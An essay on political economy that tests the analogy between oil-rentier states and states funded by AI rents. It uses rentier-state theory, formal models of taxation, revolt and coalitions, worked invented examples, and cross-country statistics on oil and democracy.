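# Oil rents and AI rents: where the resource-curse analogy holds and where it breaks

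## Rents, rentier states and the comparison with AI

A rentier state gets a large part of its revenue from rents, most often from oil, and little from taxing its citizens' work. Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s and used it to explain why several rich oil exporters had remained autocracies. They usually argued that a government that does not need its people's money has less reason to listen to them. Since 2025, some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to countries that may come to depend on income from AI. They argue that if machines do most of the paid work, governments will get their revenue from the machines' owners, and citizens will lose the leverage that working and paying taxes has given them.

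### What rent is

Suppose a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to produce and sells for 70. The 10 dollars cover the drillers' wages, the equipment, and a return high enough to keep investors from taking their money elsewhere. The other 60 dollars are rent, which is income from an asset beyond what it takes to keep the labour and capital that produce it in use. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, defines oil rents the same way, as the value of the oil minus the cost of producing it.

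If the price drops to 40 dollars, the rent falls to 30, while drilling costs the same as before. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi 1987) quotes Adam Smith making this point about land: high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from high prices. So a government can take most of the 60 dollars, through ownership, taxes or royalties, and producers will still extract the oil. Rent capture is the share of a rent that the government receives.

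AI rent is the corresponding income of owners of AI models, chips, data centres or other scarce inputs to AI. It is harder to separate from ordinary profit than oil rent is, because part of what customers pay for AI only repays spending on research and data centres, whereas nobody had to make the oil. The difference is one of degree, since oil companies also spend heavily on exploration, and Alfred Marshall, whom Beblawi also quotes, thought that strictly pure rent hardly ever occurs.

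### The rentier state

Economists in the early twentieth century used the phrase "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces the present meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who used it in 1970, writing about Iran, for a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Beblawi tightened the definition in 1987, in a chapter for *The Rentier State*, a volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani.

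In a rentier state, as Beblawi defines it, rents predominate in the economy and come from outside it. Only a few people produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends them, and the government is the main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time met all these conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, but no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it.

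Beblawi stressed that the rent must come from abroad. When a landlord collects rent from tenants in the same country, the tenants must first earn the money, so a class of landlords requires a class of producers. Rent from abroad can sustain an economy without those producers. The share of the population that works for the income also matters. A country may live off its beaches and foreign visitors, but if most of its people have to work for that income, it is not a rentier state. Beblawi also doubted that private owners could keep a large foreign rent to themselves for long, because they would either use it to take political power or lose it to politicians.

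Luciani's chapter in *The Rentier State* makes a related distinction between allocation states, which hand out income from abroad, and production states, which have to tax their domestic economy. Iraq is a recent example of an allocation state. According to Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, oil provides 90 per cent of the Iraqi state's income, and the government employs about 40 per cent of the workforce at roughly twice private-sector pay, largely to distribute the oil money.

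Rents can also come from sources other than oil. Daoud counts foreign aid to Jordan, the fees that ships pay in the Suez Canal, and the overseas dividends of the Gulf states' investment funds. Malik's *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* also includes remittances and the rents that governments create by manipulating their own economies. Ross explains that farm exports generally don't count, because farming yields little rent, employs many people and pays private growers. AI income could count, but only under a looser definition than Beblawi's. Much of it would come from domestic customers, so the AI argument has to drop the requirement that rents come from abroad and define a rentier state as one that lives largely on rents and collects little tax on its citizens' work.

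### Slower growth and weaker accountability

The geographer Richard Auty first used the term "resource curse" in print in 1993. People have since used it for two separate claims, and economists usually mean the one about slow growth. *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* (Frankel 2026) applies the term to the harm that a booming commodity sector can do to a country's overall growth, and contrasts oil producers in the Middle East and Africa with East Asian economies that grew rich with almost no resources. Much of the debate about growth goes back to a 1995 working paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who found that countries more dependent on resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades.

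The political resource curse is the claim that resource income makes government less democratic or less accountable when the state receives it. Some scholars use the term more broadly. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, includes corruption and civil war. Mahdavy and Beblawi treated the political and economic claims as a single argument, which Ross (2013) summarises in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. They argued that foreign rents made governments less accountable by sparing them the need to raise taxes, and that unaccountable governments were less likely to spend the money on development.

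The last step of that argument is the most open to exceptions. Ross has little doubt that Saudi Arabia is far richer than it would be without oil, yet it is still an absolute monarchy. Evidence that oil slows growth is therefore poor evidence of its effect on accountability, and vice versa.

### How oil money might protect a ruler

In 2001 Ross tested the political claim and found less democracy where oil and mineral exports were large relative to the economy. He also sorted the explanations for the claim into three channels and tested those.

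Ross called the best-known channel the rentier effect. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how the government spends it. This reasoning comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who needed money had to concede rights or services to get people to pay, an exchange known as tax bargaining. The government can also spend heavily on jobs, subsidies and favours to buy political quiet, which is called co-optation, and use its money to keep businesses, associations and other groups from becoming independent of the state. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, questioned the argument about taxes. He saw little sign that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of the money. Heavy taxes had led to revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

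Through the repression effect, oil revenue lets a government pay for more soldiers, police and informers to hold down its citizens, even if they want democracy as much as anyone. Ross's examples include the Republic of Congo, where an oil boom in the 1990s funded a larger army and a special presidential guard.

The modernization effect works through social change rather than through the government. On one widely held theory, economic development leads to democracy because it brings more education and more specialised work. Educated people organise more easily, and workers with scarce skills can bargain with those above them. An economy that grows by pumping oil may skip these changes and become rich without developing the kind of society that tends to demand democracy. A rich industrial country already has educated and specialised workers, so the concern with AI would be that they lose their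 bargaining power when machines take over the work, rather than that they never acquire it.

### The argument about AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the analogy at length in a series of essays in April 2025. They first argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten the powerful, by voting or by revolt. A state that lives on taxes therefore gains from schools, roads and reliable courts, and a company gains from treating irreplaceable engineers well.

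Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that can do most paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people, would end the financial part of this. Drago and Laine think such AI resembles oil more than it resembles the plough or the steam engine. Developing it takes immense capital. A few AI companies, the states where they are based and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity would control it. Those who made their living from it would not need people for revenue. A school that trains workers whom nobody will hire earns the state nothing, so on this reasoning the state stops paying for the school. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the way the owners of labour-replacing AI lose their reasons to invest in people.

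Drago and Laine also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. They expect the curse to take hold as that share approaches oil's share of the budget in Norway, at about 30 per cent, or Saudi Arabia, at 75. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Norway is an awkward example because oil revenue has not made its government unaccountable, which Drago and Laine attribute to the stable democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. If they are right, the share measures only how dependent a government has become, and how it behaves will also depend on the institutions it started with.

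Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil curse. The ruler of an oil state still needs people to manage the oil, serve in the army and run the bureaucracy, but Drago and Laine believe AI and robots could replace all of them. Oil also runs out, which gives a ruler some reason to develop other industries and the skills they require, whereas a country cannot exhaust its AI. Their claim is broader than the political resource curse because it applies to companies as well as governments and predicts poverty as well as a loss of power.

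Three months earlier, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the state. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human wishes reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The paper traces the state's dependence on people through taxes, security forces and law.

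If AI produces much of the output, it will also generate much of the tax revenue, and a government will gain less from a skilled and productive population. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent for this. Security forces also restrain a government, because it cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, and because soldiers and police can defect by refusing orders to act against the public. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop a protest before it begins. Law also depends on the judgment of human officials and judges, but AI systems that draft and interpret it could make it so complex that citizens would need an AI to deal with it at all.

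In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to plan any of this. Governments would automate because rival states were doing so and because machines cost less than officials. The paper uses rentier states only as an illustration and does not examine how closely an AI-funded state would resemble one. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes much the same break, in which production and military power no longer depend on a country's population. He treats it as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that deserves attention even if it is unlikely. He adds that AI companies might become political powers, because they could cut off a country or firm that had come to depend on their systems.

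Four things affect whether the record of oil states is a guide to the effects of AI rents. The first is ownership, which determines how much of the rent a government captures and how much stays with shareholders and other private owners. The second is location, which determines which governments can capture the rent, since the companies and data centres that earn it may be in a different country from the workers whose jobs disappear. The third is the need for human agents. Gunitsky observes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that dictators have always needed police, censors, soldiers and bureaucrats but could never trust them. AI might take over their work. The fourth is scale, the size of the rent relative to the economy, which limits how far a government could do without other taxes and how much it could hand out.

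### Political voice and living standards

The claim that life under AI rents would be "worse" than life in an oil state could mean that people would have less political voice (less power to criticise, choose and remove those who govern them) or that they would be poorer. Writers on AI often conflate the two. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI tokens (the small units of text in which companies meter the use of language models), names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and asserts that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty".

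Beblawi described nearly the opposite in the Gulf. Governments provided free or nearly free health care and schooling, which were usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Citizens paid virtually no tax and asked for little say in politics. These states succeeded in raising living standards, but their citizens' limited political voice is what the political resource curse predicts.

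Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, from shares or state payments, while their influence over the economy and the government shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. People could also lose their income but keep their political influence. A democracy whose workers had lost their wages, and which had no AI companies of its own to tax, could still hold free elections, but its government would have little to distribute.

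Over a longer period the two are harder to separate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that supports its citizens with AI income gains economic leverage over them. People who neither work nor pay taxes have little to bargain with if the government later cuts the payments. Drago and Laine have the same worry about autocrats who share their wealth because they fear revolt. Such a ruler can always return to repression, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to give him less reason to fear a revolt.

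## Theoretical models: how rents free a ruler from citizens

Political scientists have built formal models of how rents affect a ruler's dependence on citizens, mostly with oil and foreign aid in mind. Because the assumptions of a formal model are explicit, one can replace oil with AI and check which of them still hold. In the model in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013), citizens' bargaining strength depends on how much the ruler relies on them for money, political backing or military help, and on how credibly they can threaten to withdraw that support. Their credibility depends on whether they could withdraw it without leaving themselves worse off. Citizens need both kinds of strength, so workers whom the ruler badly needs have little leverage if they would go hungry after a week without pay, and people with large savings have little if nobody needs their work.

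### Taxes and the power to leave

A king can tax a landowner's fields without offering much in return, because the landowner cannot move them. A merchant can ship his goods through another port, hide them or trade less, so a heavy tax on him may bring in very little. The king will collect more if he gives the merchant a reason to keep trading, for example by ending a war that the merchant opposes.

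Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled this kind of exchange with the rise of parliaments in western Europe in mind. They concluded that governments seeking revenue may gain by deferring to taxpayers' policy preferences, and that taxpayers may get a better bargain the more easily they can move their assets. They also expected particular groups within the private sector to gain control over policy, which they thought helped to explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

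A ruler with oil revenue no longer needs most of the taxpayers' money. He also does not have to concede much to the oil producers. As Dunning explains in *Crude Democracy* (2008), oil is easy to tax because the deposits cannot move, production happens in a few places, and companies have already sunk large sums into the wells.

An invented example with three states shows how much leverage citizens lose. All amounts are in dollars per citizen per year, and each government taxes wages at 30 per cent. In the tax state, citizens earn wages of 10,000 and the government receives no rent. In the oil state, wages are the same, but the government also receives an oil rent of 8,000. In the AI state, machines do most of the work, wages have fallen to 1,000, and the government receives an AI rent of 30,000. Nobody knows whether real AI rents will be anywhere near that large, or how much of them governments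 will capture.

If everyone stopped work for a year while the wells and data centres kept running, the tax state would lose its entire revenue of 3,000. The oil state would lose 3,000 out of 11,000, or 27 per cent, and the AI state would lose 300 out of 30,300, or 1 per cent. The fall in wages contributes more to the AI state's result than its larger rent does. If AI brought in 30,000 but wages stayed at 10,000, a strike would still cost the government 9 per cent of its revenue. With wages of 1,000 and the same rent as the oil state, it would cost less than 4 per cent.

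The example leaves out strikes by oil workers, which have damaged oil states. These workers are few, but they can cut off the rent, as Iran's did in 1978 during the revolution against the shah. The staff of data centres and power stations might have similar leverage until machines can do their jobs too.

In Bates and Lien's model, people have leverage over the state when they hold wealth that it wants to tax and that they could move elsewhere. In the AI state, those people would be the owners of AI. A finished data centre is hard to move, much like an oil well, but the next data centre, the model and the company's profits could more easily go elsewhere, like a merchant's cargo. A government that lives on AI rents would therefore no longer depend on its workers but would still depend on the AI companies, and it might have to offer them low taxes, cheap electricity or lenient rules. In the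 extreme scenario that Carvalho explores, where advanced AI still takes vast capital and proprietary knowledge, the companies could even launch the equivalent of "national strikes" on whole countries, giving owners the power to stop the economy that workers once had.

Asset owners who can bargain with a ruler do not necessarily bargain for other citizens. Silve argues in *Democratic spillovers* that democratization happened only where representative bodies served the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, where wealth was concentrated, large property owners used informal ties to government to get rules that suited them, and autocratic regimes grew stronger. A state funded by AI rents is closer to the Latin American case than to a country of many small merchants, unless a large part of the population owns shares in AI.

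The history behind the model is also disputed. The usual account is that parliaments grew up where rulers were weak and short of money. Research published by the Scholars Strategy Network, a group of academics who write for the public, describes how England's Parliament took shape in the 1200s under a powerful monarchy. On this account, Parliament became effective because the crown and the most privileged families depended on each other financially. If that is right, a state strong enough to tax AI owners might be a better start for representative government than one that has to plead with them. Such a government would still rest on a bargain between a ruler and an elite, and in England it took centuries for most people to get the vote.

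### The threat of revolt

Citizens who cannot hurt a government by stopping work may still be able to overthrow it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built their theory of democratization on this threat. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that usually cannot organise. Occasionally, in a recession or after a lost war, the poor can credibly threaten a revolution in which the rich would lose nearly everything.

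The rich can respond with repression or promise to share their income. The poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep that promise once the crisis has passed. Extending the vote solves this problem because it gives the poor control over future taxes and spending. If threats recur often enough, though, the rich can stay in power just by sharing their income, since they would soon face another uprising if they stopped. *Political transition in resource economies*, which discusses this theory for resource exporters, notes that democratization begins when the elite would lose little by conceding the vote and citizens would lose little by revolting. Inequality can both encourage and hinder democratization, because it gives the poor more to gain and the rich more to lose.

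We can use the invented states to work out how much a ruler must pay citizens to prevent a revolt. Suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability p, and that success gives every citizen an equal share of the rent. If it fails, citizens get nothing and lose any payments they were getting. Each citizen who takes part also loses an amount k through injury, prison or lost income, whether or not the revolt succeeds. A citizen can therefore expect to gain p × rent per citizen − k by revolting, and will stay quiet if the ruler pays at least that much.

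Let k be 600 and p be 0.2. The oil state must pay 0.2 × 8,000 − 600, which is 1,000. The AI state must pay 5,400, because there is more to seize. If AI surveillance and automated weapons cut p to 0.02, the AI state has to pay nothing. Its payment equals the oil state's 1,000 when p is about 0.053. So these tools would have to cut a revolt's chance of success to just over a quarter of what it is in the oil state to offset the larger rent.

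| Dollars per citizen per year | Tax state | Oil state | AI state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages before tax | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Rent received by the government | 0 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Government revenue | 3,000 | 11,000 | 30,300 |
| Revenue lost in a general strike | 100% | 27% | 1% |
| Payment needed if p = 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,400 |
| Citizen's income if p = 0.2 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 6,100 |
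| Payment needed if p = 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Citizen's income if p = 0.02 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 700 |

Citizen's income here means wages after tax plus the payment. Even when a revolt has a good chance of succeeding, people in the AI state are poorer than people in the oil state, because a payment of 5,400 does not make up for the lost wages. When a revolt has almost no chance, people in the oil state live mainly on their wages, while people in the AI state have hardly any wages to live on. The contrast with real oil states would often be weaker. Many Gulf citizens earn government salaries paid from oil money, so a ruler who wanted to cut people off could cut their wages as well.

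The amounts also depend on whether the ruler keeps paying people who revolt and fail. If he did, revolt would be less risky and he would have to pay R − k/p, where R is the rent. When p is 0.2, that is 5,000 in the oil state and 27,000 in the AI state. But he could stop paying altogether at the same point as before, when p × R falls to k. That happens at a p of 0.075 in the oil state and 0.02 in the AI state.

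Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises matters more with AI than with oil. A ruler who promises 5,400 while p is 0.2 has no reason to keep paying it once p drops to 0.02. In the original model, another crisis eventually restores the threat. If automated force lowered p permanently, no such crisis would come, so citizens who foresaw this would do better to insist on votes and control over the rent while they could still threaten the ruler. Whether AI would lower p that far depends largely on whether rulers would still need soldiers and police who might refuse orders.

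### Small coalitions and free resources

A ruler can also buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves no room for this. They divide a country into its residents, the smaller group with a say in choosing the leader (the selectorate), and the still smaller group whose support the leader needs (the winning coalition). The coalition might be a few generals in a dictatorship, while in a democracy it is a large share of the voters.

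The leader can spend money on public goods, such as roads and a free press, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as cash and monopolies, which go only to the coalition. With slightly changed symbols, the budget is

R + N·t·f(g) ≥ c·g + W·z

The left side is revenue. R stands for "free resources" such as oil income and foreign aid, which come in whether or not citizens choose to work. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the amount of public goods g. The right side is spending, where c is the price of a unit of public goods, W is the size of the coalition, and z is the private payment to each member. The leader keeps the difference between revenue and spending.

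Private payments are cheap when W, the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power, is small. If he needs only ten generals, making them rich costs less than building a school system. As W grows, paying every supporter becomes too expensive, and public goods are the better buy. Small coalitions are also more loyal. A rival can offer the generals more money today, but once in office he will choose his own favourites, and each member of a selectorate of size S has only a W/S chance of being among them. With a coalition of ten and a selectorate of a thousand, that chance is 1 per cent. The generals therefore stay with the present leader for less than the rival could afford to offer.

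Some public goods, including free speech, free assembly and a free press, also make it easier to organise a revolt. When the coalition is very small, people want change but cannot organise, and when it is very large, they could organise but are fairly content. The leader is in danger between these extremes, which in the paper's numerical example means with a coalition of between 39 and 662 people. A leader in that range can provide more public goods until people no longer want to revolt, or cut them until people no longer can. In the example, cutting them was better for the leader up to a coalition of 494, and providing more was better above that.

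Cutting freedoms lowers tax revenue, because people who cannot speak, travel or get information produce less. Free resources make that loss easier to bear. They also make revolt more tempting in a small-coalition state, where ordinary people see little of the money, so the leader has to cut freedoms further. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore predict that free resources lead to fewer freedoms and less democracy only where the coalition is small and revolt is a real threat. In a large-coalition state, much of the money goes into public goods. Their statistical tests broadly supported these predictions.

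If AI replaces oil in the equation, R may become very large, and f(g) would shrink because educating people adds little to output when machines do the work. Oil has no comparable direct effect on what the rest of the population could produce. W may also fall if the leader no longer needs the officers and officials who make up much of an autocracy's coalition. These changes would make public goods a worse investment for the leader. However, AI income counts as free only to the extent that citizens neither build the systems nor buy what they produce, and citizens currently do both.

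The part of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model about revolt fits AI less well. In the model, a leader can make a revolt less likely to succeed only by cutting the public goods that help people organise. A leader with good enough surveillance and automated police would not need to cut them. He could tolerate critical newspapers and peaceful meetings because they would no longer put him at risk. Political freedoms might survive while people lost the power to change anything, so counting banned newspapers would be a poor way to measure political voice in such a state.

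Leaders generally want a smaller coalition, but its members generally resist because none of them can be sure of surviving a purge. Saddam Hussein overcame this resistance by surprise. Six days after he became president of Iraq in July 1979, he called a meeting of leading officials, announced a plot and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one by one. Guards removed them, and those who remained in the room cheered. Of the 68, 22 were later executed. AI could make purges less risky if it made the people removed easy to replace. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when insiders are. By that logic, a technology that ended the threat from the public but left generals and company heads able to stage a coup would push leaders towards autocracy.

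### When rents protect democracy

Venezuela remained a democracy in the 1960s and 1970s, while coups brought down several other South American democracies. Its democracy weakened when oil revenue collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s. Dunning argues that oil money had helped to keep Venezuelan democracy stable, and uses a simple game-theoretic model of a poor majority and a rich elite to explain how.

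The majority moves first, deciding how to distribute the oil rent and how heavily to tax the wealth the rich get from farms, factories and other private business outside the oil sector. The rich then decide whether to stage a coup, which might fail and leave them in prison or exile. If they take power, they control both the oil money and the tax rate. They also have to consider that the majority may make concessions while a coup is possible and withdraw them when the danger has passed.

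Oil makes a coup more attractive, since whoever runs the state gets the rent. But it also means the rich have less to lose under democracy, because a majority that can pay for schools and subsidies out of oil has less reason to tax private fortunes or break up large estates. *Resource Rents and the Political Regime*, the chapter in which Dunning develops the full models, applies the same reasoning to autocracies. Oil gives the elite there more reason to answer protest with repression or selective payments, but they also have less to lose by giving in to demands for democracy.

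Which effect is stronger depends partly on inequality. The more unequal private wealth is, the more the rich have to fear from redistribution, and the more oil reduces that fear. Dunning therefore expects oil dependence to support democracy in highly unequal countries and to harm it in more equal ones. This could seem encouraging for AI, which many people expect to make private wealth more unequal.

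Dunning's encouraging result assumes that the rent goes straight to the state and is separate from the private wealth of the rich, which may not hold for AI. Venezuelan landowners could keep their estates because the state paid for schools with oil revenue instead of their wealth. If the rich own the AI, the majority can get the rent only by taxing them.

Suppose that in the invented AI state the 30,000 goes to private owners instead of automatically to the government, and that the majority wants to bring everyone's income after tax back to the 7,000 of the tax state. Citizens have 700 left from their wages, so the government must take 6,300 per citizen from the owners, or 21 per cent of the rent. Taking the same sum from a state oil company would cost private business nothing, but here every dollar comes from people who might back a coup. For this part of the elite, AI works less like an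 oil boom than like a sharp rise in inequality, because it increases both what the poor can claim and what the rich have to defend.

Dunning's mechanism could still work for rich people who own land, shops or factories but little AI. Taxes on AI companies would spare them heavier taxes of their own, so they might side with the majority. It could also work if the government owned a large part of the AI industry, or had acquired a share before the profits arrived. But if most large fortunes came to consist of AI shares, few rich people would gain from taxing AI companies. And if the government owned the industry, it would control the rent directly, so the temptation to seize power to get that rent, which is the other half of Dunning's argument, would return in full.

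### Whether a little generosity would be enough

All of this assumes that people with power pay others only when they have to. Some writers reply that AI could make a country so rich that this would not matter much. The blogger Scott Alexander made a cheerful version of this argument around New Year 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a permanent underclass. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so Alexander says the worst outcome for them would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

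Alexander gave the arithmetic more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it will equal today's whole economy. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 per cent will. By his figures, Americans now redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government, so a few generous owners might keep everyone at today's standard of living. He accepts that workers whom AI replaces early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

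The argument that owners will be generous because it costs them little holds only if the economy grows a great deal. The invented AI state produces about three times as much as the tax state, and restoring people's incomes there takes 21 per cent of the rent. Taxes in rich countries already redistribute on that scale, but charity redistributes far less. If the rent were 1,000,000 per citizen instead of 30,000, the same 6,300 would be about 0.6 per cent of it. The argument is therefore more reassuring about the distant future than about the first decades of labour-replacing AI, when wages might fall faster than output rises. Owners might also prefer to use land and electricity for other things, or might enjoy having others at their mercy. Generous owners would also have to care about people in other countries, since many countries will have no AI billionaires.

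In Carvalho's much gloomier scenario, once capital no longer needs labour, elites have no incentive to support a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and have an incentive to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms. This probably goes too far as a forecast, because governments already look after many people who will never pay tax, such as the severely disabled. But it does show why the generosity argument has to rest on people's kindness or on democratic politics, since self-interest gives the ruler of the invented AI state no reason to pay anything when p is 0.02.

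Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the possibility that slight redistribution would let even the poor "live like kings". It also quotes Rudolf Laine's blog, No Set Gauge, which compares the best case to "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". That comparison is too favorable in one respect, because Norwegians can vote out a government that mishandles their oil money. People who lived on gifts from AI owners would be closer to the citizens Beblawi described in the Gulf, who had good public services and little say. AI owners would need them even less than Gulf rulers needed their citizens.

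Alexander doesn't really dispute this. He calls gradual disempowerment, coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people serious concerns, and says they are more about democracy and freedom than about poverty. So abundance may answer the fear of poverty, if it is large enough and arrives soon enough, but it would not restore people's political voice. It cannot secure living standards permanently either, because the giver or the giver's heir could decide to stop giving.

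Some proposals try to give people leverage as well as money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a targeted tax on AI services, with rebates, as one way to share the benefits of automation. It also describes an arrangement that would give people economic leverage like workers' present power to withhold their labour. A rebate alone would not give them that leverage, because refusing a payment puts no pressure on the payer. Citizens would need to control something AI owners could not do without, such as rights to compute or electricity that owners had to lease from them. The law would also have to protect those rights when doing so went against the owners' interests.

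### Existing institutions, rival owners and rival states

The invented states have no elections or courts, and their rulers need only money and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model allows for elections through the size of the leader's coalition. Free resources give a leader more reason to shrink a large coalition, but its members would oppose this because a larger coalition forces the leader to spend more on them. Wiens argues that oil tends to preserve whatever political arrangements exist when the money arrives. If citizens can already check the ruler's decisions, he has to spend the money in their interest, and the checks survive. Otherwise, the money removes any reason he might have had to grant them that power later. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, Caselli finds that windfalls left democracies unchanged but made autocracies more autocratic, which is consistent with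 Wiens's argument.

This is the best reason to think that an established democracy could stay democratic despite AI rents. It also means reforms would have to come early, because Wiens doubts that rulers who already depend on rents will willingly limit their own power. But the institutions that restrained governments in oil-rich democracies relied on judges, civil servants and soldiers whom oil could not replace. If AI could do their work, an old constitution might offer less protection against AI rents than it did against oil rents.

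Rivalry among AI owners could help citizens in a way that most oil models leave out. An oil state usually has one seller, the government, whereas several companies sell advanced AI. If they compete hard on price, customers receive part of the potential rent through lower prices, which leaves less for any ruler to seize. Owners in conflict with the government or each other may also seek public allies and may want independent courts to protect their property. None of this follows if the rivals merge, agree on prices or find it easier to share power among themselves.

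Competition between states can also either limit a ruling elite or protect it, depending on who owns the capital. In a model by Silve, capital can move to another country whose elite wants it. When the owners are outside the ruling elite, the threat that they will move their capital abroad limits what the elite can extract from the population, and more people may eventually gain a share of power. When the elite owns the capital, the foreign country may instead offer it a safe place to keep its wealth. An AI company that resisted its government could force concessions by moving its next data centre abroad, and some of those concessions might benefit ordinary citizens. If the rulers owned the company, they could move their wealth out of voters' reach in the same way.

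## Cross-country statistics: oil, state ownership and democracy

If rents make a ruler less dependent on his citizens, countries with more oil income should be less democratic than similar countries with less, and the gap should be wider where the government collects more of the rent. Political scientists have tested the link between oil and democracy for 25 years and still disagree. They have paid less attention to ownership, which matters more for AI because private companies own most of the leading systems.

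### An early estimate

Ross's 2001 study covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil dependence as fuel exports relative to GDP, scored democracy from 0 to 10, and checked whether high oil exports in one year went with a lower score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and worldwide trends. He estimated that depending on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports had none.

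The predicted damage was much smaller in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export 10 billion dollars' worth a year. It would lose 0.93 points over five years if its income per person had been 800 dollars before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it had been 8,000 dollars. Much of the difference arises because the new oil would make up 38 per cent of the poorer country's enlarged economy and 6 per cent of the richer one's. If AI rents behaved the same way, they would do little harm in a rich country unless they grew very large relative to the rest of its economy.

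Ross also tried to find out how oil harms democracy. If it does so by letting governments avoid taxation, oil's estimated effect should shrink when the calculation includes taxes, and it shrank by 17 per cent. Including military spending reduced the effect by 6 per cent, but including the number of soldiers increased it by 7 per cent. These channels therefore left most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy was also short-lived, because taxes from two or three years earlier made no clear difference.

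Other checks gave more reason for doubt. When Ross treated the Arabian Peninsula as a special case, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. He also measured oil relative to GDP, which exaggerated the dependence of poor countries because their GDP is smaller. Later studies, including his own, usually use the value of oil produced per person instead. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

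### Comparing each country with itself

Kuwait and Denmark differ in far more than oil. A fixed-effects regression deals with lasting differences of this kind by giving each country its own constant. In simplified form it is

D(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + b × oil(i,t−1) + other factors + error

where D(i,t) is the democracy score of country i in year t. The constant a(i) absorbs everything about the country that stays the same, such as its location and colonial past, and g(t) absorbs whatever happened everywhere that year. The effect of oil is b. Suppose one country has the same large oil income every year and always scores 20, while another has no oil and always scores 80. They tell us nothing about b, because their constants already account for the gap. This removes a serious source of error, but it also discards what we might have learned from countries that had oil all along and never became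 democratic.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied this method to 163 countries, with data from 1800 to 2006, and found no resource curse. If anything, oil was associated with slightly more democracy. An extra 1,000 dollars of oil income per person predicted a gain of 0.055 points on a 0-to-100 democracy scale the following year. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries individually. Higher resource income was associated with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

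Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reran these data and models but allowed the effect of oil to change over time. They pointed out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of the two centuries. Nobody produced a barrel before 1860, and the first country to produce $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars, was Mexico in 1918. Only four countries had passed that mark by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

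Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil states with their own past. Those states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Andersen and Ross then repeated Haber and Menaldo's tests comparing oil states with their neighbours, adding a break at 1980. All four estimates showed oil doing more harm to democracy after that year, and three were statistically significant.

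The simplest evidence is how often countries became democracies. The table gives the average yearly chance of a democratic transition for countries below and above each of two levels of annual oil income per person.

| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.26% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
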